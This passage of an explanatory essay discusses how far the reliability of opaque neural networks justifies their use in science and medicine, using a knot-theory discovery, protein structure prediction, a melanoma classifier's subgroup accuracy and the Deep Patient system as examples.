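The proof does not use the network, so mathematicians can check the theorem without knowing that one was involved. The false conjecture also shows why they needed a proof, since neither the network's accuracy nor the large samples had revealed the mistake.

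Duede's description of the network as opaque throughout is only partly true. The mathematicians found out which quantities it relied on to calculate signatures, though not how it calculated them. Without knowing those quantities, they would have had much less idea of what to conjecture. In Boge's terms, they reduced the second kind of opacity but not the first.

An independent check is also not always available. Duede's example of the other use of networks is predicting protein structures, where the predicted structure is itself the finding. Scientists can measure some structures in a laboratory, but the network is useful largely because they don't have to measure them all. For the rest, they have to rely on the network's track record, so computational reliabilism is more relevant here than Duede's distinction.

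### Which purposes reliability serves

| Purpose | Is reliability enough? | What else people need |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes, under conditions like those of the tests | A way to notice that conditions have changed |
| Discovery | Yes, and modest reliability may do | An independent check of the idea |
| Finding errors | No | Knowledge of what the program relies on |
| Explanation | No | An explanation that they can state and use |

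For prediction, it is easy to overlook the condition that the test cases must resemble the cases the network will be used on. The melanoma classifier learned mainly from photographs of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones. Suppose that 95 per cent of the test photographs show white skin, and that the network classifies 95 per cent of these and 60 per cent of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is then 93 per cent, which looks excellent. In a clinic where half of the patients have darker skin, the same network would be right only about 78 per cent of the time.

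Separate records for different groups of cases would reveal this weakness, and they can also help people find errors. The researchers who built Deep Patient noticed the problem with diabetes because they had measured its accuracy for each disease. But to suggest a cause, they also had to know that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups and think about what the network might be using. A single overall figure would have been even less useful, since knowing that a program is right 99 times out of 100 doesn't help anyone identify the wrong answer.

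Unreliability matters less in discovery, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. But if the knot network had done no better than guessing, the mathematicians might have given up on a connection that exists without anyone noticing the mistake.

The difference between prediction and explanation matters when people act on a prediction. If Deep Patient predicts that someone will probably develop a disease, a doctor mainly needs the network to be reliable to decide whether to examine that person more often. But to prevent the disease, she has to know what causes it. Suppose the network assigns a higher risk to patients whose doctors have ordered many tests. Ordering fewer tests would then lower the predicted risk without making anyone healthier, and would also make the network's past accuracy a worse guide to its future accuracy.
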